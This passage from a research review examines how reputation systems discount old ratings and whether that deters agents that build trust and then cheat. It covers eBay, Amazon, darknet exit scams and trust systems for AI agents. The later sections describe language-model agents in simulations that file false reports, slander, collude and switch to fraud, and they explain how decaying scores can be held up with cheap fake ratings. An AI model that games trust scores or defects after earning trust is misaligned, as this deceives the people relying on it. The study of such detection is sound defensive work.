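An agent with one chance left behaves best, because it will lose everything if it gets another mark. Each extra chance makes the first mark less serious. The largest workable limit is two, because with a limit of three, an agent with a clean record would behave well only 46% of the time and trusters would refuse it.

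Aperjis and colleagues show that publishing an agent's total number of encounters alongside its marks doesn't let it receive more marks before trusters stop dealing with it. They also test forgetting, using rules that randomly reset an agent's marks to zero, and find that it does not improve outcomes. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, forgetting helps trusters rediscover an agent that has become more reliable, but it cannot do so here because the agents are all alike. Aperjis and colleagues' model allows temporary suspension, but only with a richer record than a simple count.

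### Penalties that grow with each offence

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested unequal treatment of good and bad conduct with language models in simulations of social media marketing, competition between chatbots and a shared fishery. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some had been trained on bad advice or insecure code from unrelated fields, and others were instructed to win aggressively or to abuse the rules.

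Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and a successful report removed the accused agent. Bad agents filed false reports against competitors. When every report led to removal, good agents in two of the three environments disappeared almost as fast as the bad agents trained on harmful data. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a score for the reliability of its reports. The score covers only reports, but like a record of general conduct, it has to deal with agents that mix good and bad entries.

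The symmetric version is a Beta score that starts at 2/3. After v valid reports and f false ones, it equals (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). The asymmetric version counts each false report k times in the denominator. The escalating version counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on. The table uses k = 3.

| Reports filed | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
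| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 valid, 100 false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 95 valid, 5 false | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 950 valid, 50 false | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

If half of an agent's reports are false, its score settles at about 0.50 under the symmetric rule and 0.25 under the asymmetric one, and can stay there forever. Under the escalating rule, its score keeps falling.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the symmetric and escalating rules in 12 combinations of environment and bad actor. They scored each rule on how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones, with 1 being no better than chance. The escalating rule did better in 10 of the 12 combinations and never scored below 1.77. They did not test the plain asymmetric rule in this comparison, so the evidence that it is weak comes from the formula.

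A harsher rule, which removed any agent after a single rejected report, gave less consistent results. It scored 6.83 among chatbots explicitly told to abuse the system, compared with 1.83 for the escalating rule. But it scored 0.72, worse than chance, among chatbots trained on bad advice and insecure code. Good agents made occasional mistakes, and the small language model that checked reports made others, so this rule removed many of the agents it was supposed to protect.

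The experiments are weaker evidence about late defection because the bad agents were bad from the first round, rather than building a reputation first. Each simulation also lasted only 15 rounds, too short to show what escalation does to a long-lived agent with a small error rate. In the last row of the table, an agent that is right 95% of the time falls to 0.20 after 1,000 reports, which is lower than where the asymmetric rule leaves an agent that is wrong half the time.

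Ye and Steinhardt's score counts every past report, and a finite memory would remove this problem. If the escalating formula counted only the last 100 reports, the agent with a 5% error rate would stay at about 0.68 however long it worked, while an agent with false information in half of its reports would score about 0.01.

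## What have online marketplaces shown?

eBay has limited its main seller percentage to the last twelve months since 2008, and Amazon usually does the same for the businesses that sell through its site. Both rules are forgetting at a very large scale. But neither company adopted its rule as an experiment, and the closest field evidence of late defection comes from eBay's earlier years, when the percentage covered a seller's entire history.

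### What buyers see on eBay

eBay's *Seller ratings*, a help page for buyers, describes two numbers that appear with a seller's username. One is the percentage of ratings that are positive, and the other shows how many ratings the seller has received. The percentage counts only transactions from the last twelve months, according to Web Retailer's *eBay Feedback*, a guide for sellers, while the count goes back to the seller's first day. Older comments stay on the profile for anyone who looks.

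The percentage used to be a lifetime figure as well. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) gives two reasons for limiting it to a year: recent ratings better represent a seller's performance, and a year is long enough to keep one bad transaction from weighing too heavily. In *Online Workshop* (Indraneel, 2008), a discussion thread on eBay's Indian site, an employee added that many members had asked why a single negative rating could affect their score for years. Neither page mentions sellers who build up trust and then exploit it.

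The change still makes a sudden defection more visible. Suppose a seller makes 3,000 sales a year for ten years, a third of buyers leave ratings, and 99% of those ratings are positive. If the seller then starts cheating, it takes 103 extra negative ratings to bring the lifetime percentage of positive ratings below 98%, but only 11 to do the same to a twelve-month percentage.

eBay has since given some of that sensitivity back. During 2025 in Britain and the United States, and from January 2026 in Canada, it began leaving positive ratings itself. eBay's *Updates to Feedback* explains that a British seller receives one when a tracked order arrives on time and the buyer neither leaves a rating nor reports a problem. Only about one buyer in three leaves feedback, according to the company's announcement as quoted in cllct's *eBay aims to boost seller trust with Automated Feedback feature*. If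 every silent sale in the example earned an automatic positive, it would take 52 extra negatives to bring the seller below 98%. A buyer who complains later can still cancel the automatic rating, but tracking confirms only that a parcel arrived, not what was in it.

The 2008 changes also made buyers wait seven days before leaving a negative or neutral rating for an active "PowerSeller" (eBay's label for established high-volume sellers) who had been registered for at least a year. eBay argued that buyers had fewer bad experiences with these sellers and that the wait would encourage buyers to talk to them first. It also meant that a seller who built up a long good record and then defected had an extra week before bad ratings appeared.

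Comparing sellers' conduct before and after May 2008 would not isolate the effect of the shorter memory, because eBay made other changes that month. It stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, which removed a common form of retaliation. It also deleted negatives left by suspended members and began counting neutral ratings in the percentage. According to ChannelX (2008), a trade news site, eBay later said that the recalculation had reduced the percentages of 10% of sellers, by 0.5% on average, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the shorter window from those of the other changes.

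eBay also keeps a second record that buyers mostly can't see. On the 20th of each month it assigns every seller a level, based on late deliveries, cancelled orders and unresolved complaints. eBay's *Monitoring and improving your seller performance* gives a look-back period of three or twelve months, depending on how much the seller has sold. The shorter period applies to sellers with more than 400 transactions in the past three months, so eBay forgets faster when it has more recent evidence to use.

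### Amazon's fallback to the lifetime figure

Amazon's rule depends on volume in a different way. In *Feedback rating display question*, a thread on Amazon's forum for sellers, one seller quotes the company's help page and an Amazon employee endorses the answer. A seller with more than ten ratings in the past year gets a percentage based on those twelve months, while a seller with fewer gets one based on all its ratings.

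The fallback prevents a small seller's score from depending on two or three ratings, but it also protects a dormant account. Suppose a seller earned 990 positive ratings out of 1,000, stopped trading for a year, then returned and cheated everyone. After nine negatives, the displayed figure would still be 98.1%. After eleven, it would switch to the figure for the past twelve months, which would be 0%. Someone who bought or stole the account would have the same protection.

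These figures may influence few purchases anyway. Amazon puts seller ratings on secondary screens that few customers see, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Makes Bad Seller Reviews Worse*. The positive share of ratings for sellers on its US site fell from 92.1% in 2020 to 84.7% in 2025. Many of the bad ratings concern late deliveries or poor packaging by Amazon's own warehouses, so the fall is a poor measure of how honest the sellers were.

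### What follows a first negative rating

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) used profile ratings to reconstruct the histories of 819 eBay sellers. They picked sellers of four standard products: a gold coin, a set of silver coins, an IBM laptop and a Beanie Baby. According to the FBI, laptops and Beanie Babies attracted the most complaints of online auction fraud. They collected the data monthly from October 2002 to March 2003, but the profiles went back to each seller's start. The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative.

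A seller's weekly sales grew by about 7% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 7% a week afterwards. The version published in 2010 gives 5% growth and 8% decline. After ten weeks at the 2010 rates, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would have 163 a week without the negative rating and 43 with it.

Later negatives had much less effect on sales. This differs greatly from the simplest model of score decay, in which the response is proportional and one negative among 400 ratings would cut a seller's income by 0.25%. Buyers seem to have reacted to the loss of a perfect record. When buyers react that strongly to a first negative, a longer window may deter defection better than a very short one.

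The second negative comment also arrived about 25% sooner than the first. Cabral and Hortaçsu explain this with a model like that of Kreps and colleagues, in which a strategic seller works hard to protect a spotless record and makes less effort after losing it. To check whether buyers had simply become harsher, they had a student compare the first and second negative comments without knowing which was which. The student judged the second nastier in 51% of cases, no different from chance.

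That check covers the tone of the comments but not the decision to leave one. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) examines negative ratings that buyers left by mistake and that later disappeared from the seller's profile. While such a rating was visible, other buyers were more likely to leave ratings, and those ratings were more likely to be negative. Some of the 25% may therefore come from buyers who would otherwise have left no rating. But a seller might also slacken after losing a perfect record to someone else's error, so the study doesn't cleanly separate changes in buyers' behavior from changes in sellers' behavior.

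The same result affects the sales figures. Cabral and Hortaçsu had no record of older sales, so they estimated them from the number of ratings, assuming that a steady share of buyers left one. If buyers rate more often after a seller receives a negative rating, this method overstates sales in those weeks, and sales fell by more than Cabral and Hortaçsu estimated.

### Sellers who are about to leave

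The finding closest to late defection is that shortly before leaving eBay, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave. Game theory predicts such a decline when players know which round is last. A seller that knows it is leaving has no later sales to protect, so it can take payment for goods it never ships or describe a worn coin as perfect.

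A failing business would leave much the same record. A seller running out of money may ship late and stop answering emails without having planned to cheat anyone. Bad ratings could also cause the exit by cutting sales until the seller gives up. Or eBay may have suspended the seller, leaving customers with unfilled orders. And once one negative rating appears, more buyers may decide to report their own bad experiences, as Hui, Klein and Stahl found.

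Order data would help distinguish sellers who planned to defect from those whose businesses were failing. A seller planning to defect would want as many orders as possible in its last weeks, perhaps for unusually expensive goods, while a failing seller would probably receive fewer and fewer orders. It would also help to know whether the seller had the goods in stock and whether it returned under another name. An average across all departing sellers can hide a few who cheated every customer among many who only became careless.

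All of these departures happened before eBay adopted the twelve-month percentage, so we can't tell from them whether faster forgetting would have prevented any. A shorter window could have warned the last customers sooner, but a seller that has already decided to abandon its account loses little when its score drops.

### Exit scams

The intention is clearer in cases from darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell illegal drugs. Buyers typically pay into escrow, where the market's operator holds the money until the goods arrive. In March 2015, the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest such markets, shut the site and vanished with an estimated $12 million in bitcoin. US prosecutors accused three men of doing the same with about $11 million from Wall Street Market in 2019.

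An operator has to behave well for months or years before stealing the money in escrow is worth much, because the amount grows with the number of people who trust the market. Ratings did not prevent these thefts because they covered only vendors, and an operator's record would have been clean until then anyway.

Vendors can run a smaller version of the same scheme. A vendor with excellent ratings asks buyers to release their payments before delivery, perhaps in return for a discount, then takes the money for a large batch of orders and ships nothing. A short window would make the first complaints stand out, but buyers expect to wait a week or more for a parcel, so most of the theft may be over before anyone complains.

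These episodes show that people do build trust and then take everything at once. We don't know how often this happens, because nobody has counted the operators who could have stolen the escrow and chose not to. Some markets have tried to limit what an operator can take by using escrow in which at least two of the buyer, the vendor and the market must approve any payment.

### Whether buyers look at recent ratings

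Forgetting old ratings can change a seller's income only if buyers respond to the score it alters. Cabral and Hortaçsu happened to collect data before and after 1 March 2003, when eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings, which buyers had previously had to work out for themselves. Before that date, the share of negatives in a seller's history had no detectable relationship with the prices it received. Afterwards, an extra percentage point of negatives was associated with a price roughly 10% lower. Only about two weeks of data followed the change, so that estimate is very uncertain, but its direction suggests that buyers react to whatever figure the site displays.

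In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) found something similar when they surveyed 239 people about restaurant ratings. While 93.7% used the average rating to choose a restaurant, far fewer paid attention to the trend. In their example, a restaurant that gets two stars for a year and then four stars for a year has the same average as one that went from four to two, though most diners would prefer the one that is improving.

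They then used the full rating histories of 4,101 Seattle restaurants on the review site Yelp to estimate each restaurant's current quality, giving more weight to recent reviews and to more accurate reviewers. The simple average drifted further from this estimate as reviews accumulated. By the end of the period, between 19% and 41% of the averages differed from the estimate by more than 0.15 stars, depending on whether a general downward trend in ratings reflected worse food or a change in who wrote reviews. This supports forgetting as a way to track restaurants that change, but losing a good chef is different from planning to cheat customers. The data also don't show who chose to eat where.

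Buyers also value a long record in its own right. In an experiment that Cabral and Hortaçsu describe, Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay seller offer identical postcards under his own name and under new ones. He earned about 8% more under his own profile, which had 2,000 positives and one negative, than under a profile with ten positives and no negatives. eBay shows the lifetime count next to the twelve-month percentage, so an established seller keeps this advantage after its old ratings drop out of the percentage, even if it has turned dishonest.

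### Badges that sellers must keep earning

A certification badge is a coarser kind of trust record. eBay reviews its badge holders every month, so a seller that stops meeting the standard loses the badge whatever it did in earlier years. In 2009, eBay replaced its PowerSeller badge with the more demanding Top Rated Seller badge. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, compared product categories where the new standard made certification much harder with categories where it made little difference.

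Some established sellers improved their service to keep the badge. More new sellers entered the categories where certification had become harder, until the market settled. One likely reason is that uncertified sellers looked better on average once some good sellers had lost their badges. The newcomers included more very good and more very bad sellers than before. Overall quality rose slightly.

Sellers' effort to stay certified is evidence that they will work to keep something they can lose soon. But this evidence concerns ordinary diligence, and eBay changed how demanding the standard was, not how quickly past conduct stopped counting. Elfenbein and co-authors found that the Top Rated badge on eBay's British site helped sellers with short records most. The badge partly replaced the long history these sellers lacked, so a market that shortens everyone's visible history may come to rely more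 on certification.

In 2016, eBay also removed most customer reports from the badge's criteria and added direct measures of what sellers do, such as how fast they ship, according to Hui, Jin and Liu in *Designing Quality Certificates*. Luck affects these measures less than it affects customers' opinions, so honest sellers are less likely to lose the badge by accident. But a seller who ships counterfeits quickly can still score well on shipping speed.

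*From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing memory itself. A large online marketplace with two tiers of certification added a third, which depended less on a seller's history than the top tier did and was also easier to reach. Any effect on sellers could therefore come from the shorter memory, the lower standard or the extra tier. None of the marketplace studies here, including this one, randomly varies the speed of forgetting and then measures late defection.

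### How much history a buyer needs

If sellers never changed, buyers would not need most of the record. Hui, Klein and Stahl followed sellers who first listed items on eBay in March 2011 and fitted a model in which each seller is permanently of high or low quality. In this model, high-quality sellers sometimes disappoint buyers, low-quality sellers sometimes satisfy them, and buyers are more willing to report good experiences than bad ones. In a separate survey, online shoppers estimated a 70% chance that a new seller is of high quality.

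Even with these biased ratings, the simulated buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions, when the seller had about 17 ratings. Thousands of older ratings would add little, so a short window seems to lose little accuracy, at least for a busy seller.

However, the calculation assumes that sellers do not defect late. The model counts a strategic seller that behaves well for its first 25 sales as high-quality, and the 95% figure does not measure how that seller will behave on the 26th.

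Sellers can also acquire good ratings that never reflected good quality. *Harvesting Ratings* models a new seller that knows whether its product is good, while customers don't. Customers rate value for money, and only if they feel strongly enough to justify the effort. Suppose a product is worth $10 and leaving a rating takes $5 worth of effort. At a price of $2, the buyer is $8 better off and leaves a positive rating. At $9, she leaves no rating, and at $20 she leaves a negative one. Later customers see the rating but not the price the buyer paid, so a seller with a bad product can start with a deep discount, collect good ratings and then charge as if the product were good.

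This resembles late defection in that the seller offers discounts to earn trust and profits from it later, although the product never gets worse. Once customers know that a good rating may reflect a discount, they trust new sellers less, and some good sellers never enter the market. The model has only a few periods and no forgetting rule. If only recent ratings counted, those earned through discounts would expire and the seller would have to discount again, but an honest newcomer's first ratings would expire just as fast.

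The paper suggests showing the price paid alongside ratings and discouraging very deep discounts by new sellers. It also warns against making ratings easier to leave, because a discount then brings in more positive ratings. As evidence, it cites a study by Cabral and Li in which paying eBay buyers $1 to leave a rating reduced negative ratings by 22%. Amazon nevertheless made rating easier in August 2025 by letting customers rate sellers with stars alone. Its *Update to seller feedback experience* (2025) predicted that many sellers' averages would rise, because satisfied customers who had not been leaving ratings would start to do so.

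### What refunds and bans contribute

eBay protects buyers with more than seller scores. If a seller fails to resolve a complaint within three business days, the buyer can ask eBay to step in under its Money Back Guarantee. eBay can also charge higher fees to sellers with poor records, limit what they sell, hold their payments, or suspend their accounts.

These measures reduce the gain from cheating, regardless of the seller's score. Suppose a seller can take $100 by shipping an empty box, and the lower score would cost it $30 in later business. The score alone won't deter it. If 80% of victims get their money back from the seller, the expected gain falls to $20, which is less than the $30 loss, so the same drop in score is now enough to deter it. An observer who saw only the ratings and the low rate of fraud might credit the ratings alone for that low rate.

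eBay also suspends sellers, so it doesn't rely on the twelve-month percentage alone to protect buyers. It can forget an old complaint about slow postage while keeping a fraudulent account closed for good, so the sellers whose bad ratings expire are mostly ones it has chosen not to remove. A market that copied the twelve-month window without the refunds and suspensions would have a much weaker system than eBay's.

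## How do rating systems for AI agents forget, and what have tests shown?

eBay's percentage covers a year of ratings. Cairn, the system that Chard and colleagues built for AI agents and their tools, halves the weight of each rating every three days. ERC-8004, a public standard for registering and rating agents, has no forgetting rule, so everyone who reads its ratings decides how much the old ones count. In simulations, Cairn caught nearly all the agents that turned bad on a fixed schedule. But neither its tests nor those of rival designs let an agent decide freely when to defect, so they provide little evidence on whether forgetting deters defection.

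### How Cairn computes a score

An agent that uses Cairn looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before relying on it, and rates it afterwards. The rating runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and has a weight, normally 1 if the agent used what it is rating and 0.5 if it only inspected it. To reduce the effort of rating, Chard and colleagues wrote an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code, in which a small language model judges the results of tool calls and submits the ratings.

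Cairn keeps the two totals of the Beta score, α and β. A rating s with weight w adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. The mean, μ, is the ordinary Beta score, and the evidence left after decay is n = (α − 1) + (β − 1). Cairn then computes a confidence

c = n/(n + k), with k = 3,

and reports the score

c × μ + (1 − c) × 0.5.

The confidence term pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little recent evidence. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0. One rating of zero lowers its mean to 1/3, but its confidence is then 1/4, so the score falls only to 0.458. By default, Cairn does not recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3.

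Only new ratings from others keep an agent's score from returning to 0.5, so its highest possible score depends on how often others use the agent. Under these formulas, a flawless agent with one full-weight rating a day never scores above 0.72. With ten ratings a day it can reach 0.95, and with 100 it can reach 0.99. If the agent with ten ratings a day then sits idle, its score falls to 0.70 after ten days and 0.50 after thirty.

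Bad scores fade just as fast. An agent that has cheated ten times a day for weeks has a score of about 0.05. After ten idle days its score is back at 0.30, and after thirty it is about the same as a newcomer's. Waiting cannot lift the score above 0.5, so the agent has to do good work to raise it further.

Suppose customers will use any agent that scores at least 0.5, and an agent with a perfect record and ten ratings a day begins to cheat on every job. Over three days, its good evidence halves while bad evidence builds up to the same amount, so its score reaches 0.5 after 30 cheats. An agent with 100 ratings a day would also take three days to reach 0.5, but would cheat 300 times. Without decay, a year of good work at ten jobs a day would allow 3,650 cheats. If customers required a score of 0.9 instead, the first agent's score in Cairn would fall below that threshold at its third cheat.

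Decay also makes slander easier. The agent that gets ten ratings a day never holds more than about 44 ratings' worth of evidence, so 44 false ratings of zero in a single hour would outweigh its whole record. Without decay, slanderers would need more than 3,650 false ratings after the first year.

Old ratings eventually stop affecting a Cairn score, but Cairn never deletes them. Anyone can request the ratings behind a score or see how they have changed over time, so a careful customer can still find a fraud long after it has stopped affecting the score. In the credit models of Elul and Gottardi and of Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, by contrast, forgetting helps because lenders or buyers cannot see the old entry.

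Customers can also fail to notice the forgetting. Cairn calculates the decay when someone requests a score but saves the result only when a new rating arrives. In a program that relies on a stored copy, the score stays the same for days and then jumps. Chard and colleagues advise checking the score again before each decision.

### What Cairn's simulations tested

Chard and colleagues ran their simulations with 100 random seeds and k set to 5. In each interaction, one agent picked another, asked it for an answer, learned whether the answer was right, and submitted a rating. Honest raters gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

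For agents that made mistakes at a fixed rate, the final scores were within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average. Scores this close require a steady supply of ratings. With one rating a day and a k of 3, a flawless agent would score at least 0.28 too low.

Camouflaged agents switched from right answers to wrong ones. Cairn flagged 95% of them before the simulation ended, and it flagged the rest in longer runs. What happened next depended on how others chose whom to ask. When they picked each agent with a probability proportional to its score, a flagged agent was rarely asked, and its bad ratings began to fade. As its score drifted back towards 0.5, others started to ask it again, received wrong answers and gave it new bad ratings.

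This cycle is easier for the defector than the one in Liu and Skrzypacz's model, where a strategic agent had to do several good jobs to restore its record. Cairn's camouflaged agents got more customers just because time passed, without giving another right answer.

#### Why strict exclusion made detection worse

Chard and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing agents when some of them always lied. They scored the detection of liars with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged agents that are liars) and recall (the share of liars that the system flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it equals 1 only if both are perfect and is low if either is low.

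| How agents chose whom to ask | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only those with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

If the system never flagged an honest agent by mistake, an F1 of 0.07 would mean it found only about 4% of the liars. The strict filter stopped sending work to low-rated agents, so nobody filed the further ratings that would have confirmed they were lying. Decay makes this worse by weakening the few ratings those agents already had.

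But a low F1 does not mean that customers received more wrong answers. A dishonest agent does no harm if nobody hires it, so the filter may protect its users while leaving too little evidence to warn anyone else. Someone still has to test low-rated agents occasionally, at some risk, as in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's market. Mittal's known-answer tests would reduce that risk.

#### Detection and deterrence

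The camouflaged agents were scripted to change their behavior after a set number of answers, regardless of how long their ratings would last or how many customers they could lose. The 95% figure therefore measures how well Cairn detects a change in conduct. It can't show whether the prospect of a lower score would have kept an agent honest for longer.

Chard and colleagues varied the routing rule and the number of dishonest raters, but they don't report comparing half-lives. We don't know how much of the 95% came from forgetting, since a lifetime average would also catch some of these agents eventually. A test of deterrence would have to pay the agents for their work, tell them how the score discounts old ratings and let them choose when to cheat. Repeating it with different half-lives would show whether faster forgetting led to less cheating.

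The simulations also included slanderers, which gave wrong answers and rated every other agent zero. While slanderers were a minority, Cairn flagged almost no honest agents, but as their numbers approached those of the honest raters, it came to flag nearly all the honest agents. Colluding groups that praised their own members escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. With a three-day half-life, attackers need a majority only among recent ratings, so they could gain control during a quiet week even if honest raters had been far more numerous over the year.

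There is less evidence from real use. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings separated good commenters from poor ones and barely correlated with the platform's own popularity points. This supports the idea that automatic ratings can pick up quality, but three comments per agent are too few to show whether Cairn would detect a change in behaviour.

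### ERC-8004 leaves forgetting to the reader

ERC-8004 defines three registries that run as programs on a blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a description of its services. The reputation registry lets anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators rate it. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as having someone re-run a job with money at stake.

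Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the standard on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base networks from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. By then, owners had registered 173,473 agents, but only 3% to 15% of those on each network had a valid description and listed a service. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three networks, so in practice customers could rely only on the ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also leaves out the validation registry because it held so little data.

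The reputation registry in Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard does not calculate an official score, and a draft of the standard leaves any complex scoring to outside services. The registry's summary function returns the plain average of an agent's ratings. Readers can filter the ratings by reviewer and by tag (a label for what a rating measures), but not by date. Anyone who relies on this function therefore gets a lifetime average, the most forgiving rule for an experienced agent that starts to cheat.

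A reader of the ratings can still discount old ones, with some extra work. The registry does not store a date with each rating, so other programs on the blockchain cannot apply a half-life in days. Programs outside the blockchain can recover the dates from its public log and then apply any forgetting rule they like. Nobody can erase ratings from the log, and when a reviewer withdraws one, the registry only marks it as withdrawn.

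One agent can therefore have several scores at once, as Gatta and colleagues also point out. After 1,000 good jobs and then six cheats, the summary function would give an agent 99.4%, while a service that counted only the last 50 jobs would give it 88%. The agent could lose every customer who uses the second service and still find work among those who use the average, so the penalty for defecting depends on which rules its customers use.

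The log could also support forgetting rules triggered by events. When an owner sells an agent's token, the ratings go with it, so someone could buy a good record to exploit it. Because the log records each sale, a scoring service could discard all ratings from before the latest sale. It could not do the same when an owner replaces the model behind the agent, because that can be done without leaving a trace on the blockchain.

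### Who writes the ratings

These rules matter only if the ratings reflect real work, and most ratings on ERC-8004 probably don't. The table shows the figures Xiong and colleagues collected.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Average ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Ratings with no stated proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
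| Ratings from reviewers that look coordinated | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, one funder gave 20 reviewers their first funds, and those reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, or 74% of the network's total. Xiong and colleagues treat a shared source of first funds as a sign that one party controls several reviewers. A platform might also fund accounts for many separate users, so a shared source doesn't prove fraud. The pattern of ratings also suggests automation. On Base, an operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts then did nothing more.

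At the start of December 2026, Aspern, a company that sells data about agent markets, listed 911,582 ratings, of which ten addresses had written 34%. It also found that 92% of rated agents had only one rater. Nobody else has confirmed these figures, and they aren't directly comparable with those in the academic study because they cover a later period. Both sets of figures suggest that a few reviewers have a great deal of influence.

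With two to seven ratings per agent, a 50-job window would usually contain the entire record. Forgetting keeps a long honest past from outweighing recent cheating, but that problem hardly arises with so few ratings. False evidence is the more pressing problem, and forgetting can make it worse. If a service applied Cairn's formula to the ratings on Base, an operator could hold an otherwise unrated agent's score near 0.95 by adding ten fake ratings a day, at a cost of about three cents a day and less than $10 a year. A genuine complaint would lose 90% of its weight after ten days, while the operator kept adding new fake ratings.

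Some of the weaknesses are unrelated to a rating's age. Reviewers can enter almost any number as a rating, and some use the field to record an agent's revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, a median or trimmed average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence. They also recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify, and that the cost of submitting a rating rise with its influence. If ratings became expensive to fake, it would be much harder to use false ones to meet Cairn's demand for fresh evidence.

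*AgentValve* (2026) cites these findings as a reason not to rely directly on the ratings when authorising payments. It instead limits how much trust can flow from honest agents to a connected group, so the group gains nothing by creating more identities.

### Other designs

Four other proposals handle old evidence in different ways. Two of them, Mittal's and *Deliberative Curation*, were mentioned earlier. *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trust system for markets in which language models hire one another, and *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a framework for rating software agents.

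| Proposal | How old evidence loses weight | Tested on agents that choose when to defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal | It expires after a set term or when the model changes | No, the paper has no experiments |
| Chishti and colleagues | Recent evidence counts for more, by an unspecified amount | No, there is no implementation |
| *Deliberative Curation* | It loses about 1% of its weight per round | Not separately: some simulated agents build trust and then exploit it |
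| Wang and colleagues | There is no decay rule, but a sudden change in behaviour lowers trust | Partly: language models play providers that start honestly and switch to fraud |

Mittal's rule that earlier evidence expires when an agent's model changes works well for accidental decline, such as when an operator switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. It works poorly against late defection, because an agent that planned to cheat all along doesn't need a new model and would keep its good record. The rule also fails if nobody notices the change. If bad evidence expires too, an operator with a poor record has a reason to announce an update, although the agent would then have to pass new tests. Mittal argues that false claims become unprofitable once the cost of keeping them up, through tests and repeated dealings, exceeds the gain. This mathematical argument is about agents that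 overstate their skill, not skilled agents waiting to cheat.

Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each type of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, all checked by experts. A client needs an audit of software that controls $10 million. The first agent would rank higher on a single score, but with separate records its debugging wouldn't count for this job. Separate records make it harder to build trust on easy work and then cheat on something valuable, a weakness of fast forgetting in Fan and colleagues' simulations. They don't stop an agent that is willing to do honest audits first. The proposal also lets later disputes change how an old job counts, so a fraud discovered after a year could still damage the agent's record, whereas a short window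 would have discarded the job by then.

#### A warning about fast decay

*Deliberative Curation* warns that scores can decay too fast. Honest reviewers who take a break may lose influence, while malicious ones can keep their scores high by staying very active, even as the quality of their work falls. If enough honest reviewers lose influence, the malicious ones could decide what counts as a good review.

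Under the protocol's formula, a break harms a reviewer less directly than this suggests. The score doesn't change during the break, but the next mistake lowers it more. If a reviewer with 90 good entries and 10 bad ones stays away for 230 rounds, those entries count as only 9 and 1. One bad review then lowers the score to 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the same mistake before the break.

The simulation behind the protocol used 100 agents, 5% or 10% of which built trust before exploiting it. Weighting votes by reputation raised the share of accepted entries that were good by 3.2 percentage points in the milder setting and 6.9 in the harsher one. These figures combine the late defectors with lazy, malicious and malfunctioning agents, so they don't show how well the protocol handled late defection. The decay rate stayed the same throughout, so the warning about fast decay is untested.

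#### Language models that switch to fraud

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing agents that make their own decisions. They ran a market of 100 agents for 100 rounds, in which the language model GPT-5 Nano chose strategies and wrote the answers. They assigned one group of providers to start with high-quality work and then switch to fraud. These providers sometimes returned to honest work to recover trust, but their trust values stayed the lowest of any group.

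Ev-Trust treats trust as the probability that a provider is trustworthy and updates it after every answer, based on how well the answer fits the request and how far it departs from the provider's usual answers. Wang and colleagues describe older trust as fading as new evidence comes in. The update formula alone doesn't make it fade, because each answer multiplies the odds that the provider is trustworthy, and the order of the answers doesn't matter. If a good answer doubles the odds and a bad one halves them, a provider that has given 20 good answers can give 20 bad ones before its trust returns to its starting level. Trust can fall sooner because it also includes other agents' opinions and because a sudden change in behaviour counts against the provider. But the system detects such changes by comparing each answer with a running average, so steady fraud may soon stop looking unusual.

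In the tests, the fraudulent providers took part in 9.5% of interactions under Ev-Trust, 17.0% under the Beta score, and 12.9% and 23.0% under the two other methods. Ev-Trust did less well against providers that always did cheap, poor work. They took part in 14.2% of interactions, compared with 10.1% under the best alternative.

The paper also derives a condition for honest work to be more profitable than fraud. The extra business that trust brings must be worth more than what the provider saves by cheating. Suppose a job pays $15, good work costs $5, and fraud costs an average of $2 in penalties. If the provider gives future business full weight, a trusted provider must be at least 20 percentage points more likely to get hired than a distrusted one. Slow or noisy scores narrow that gap and make fraud more attractive. This deterrence condition compares providers that are always honest with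 providers that always cheat, so it doesn't cover one that waits for the best moment to cheat.

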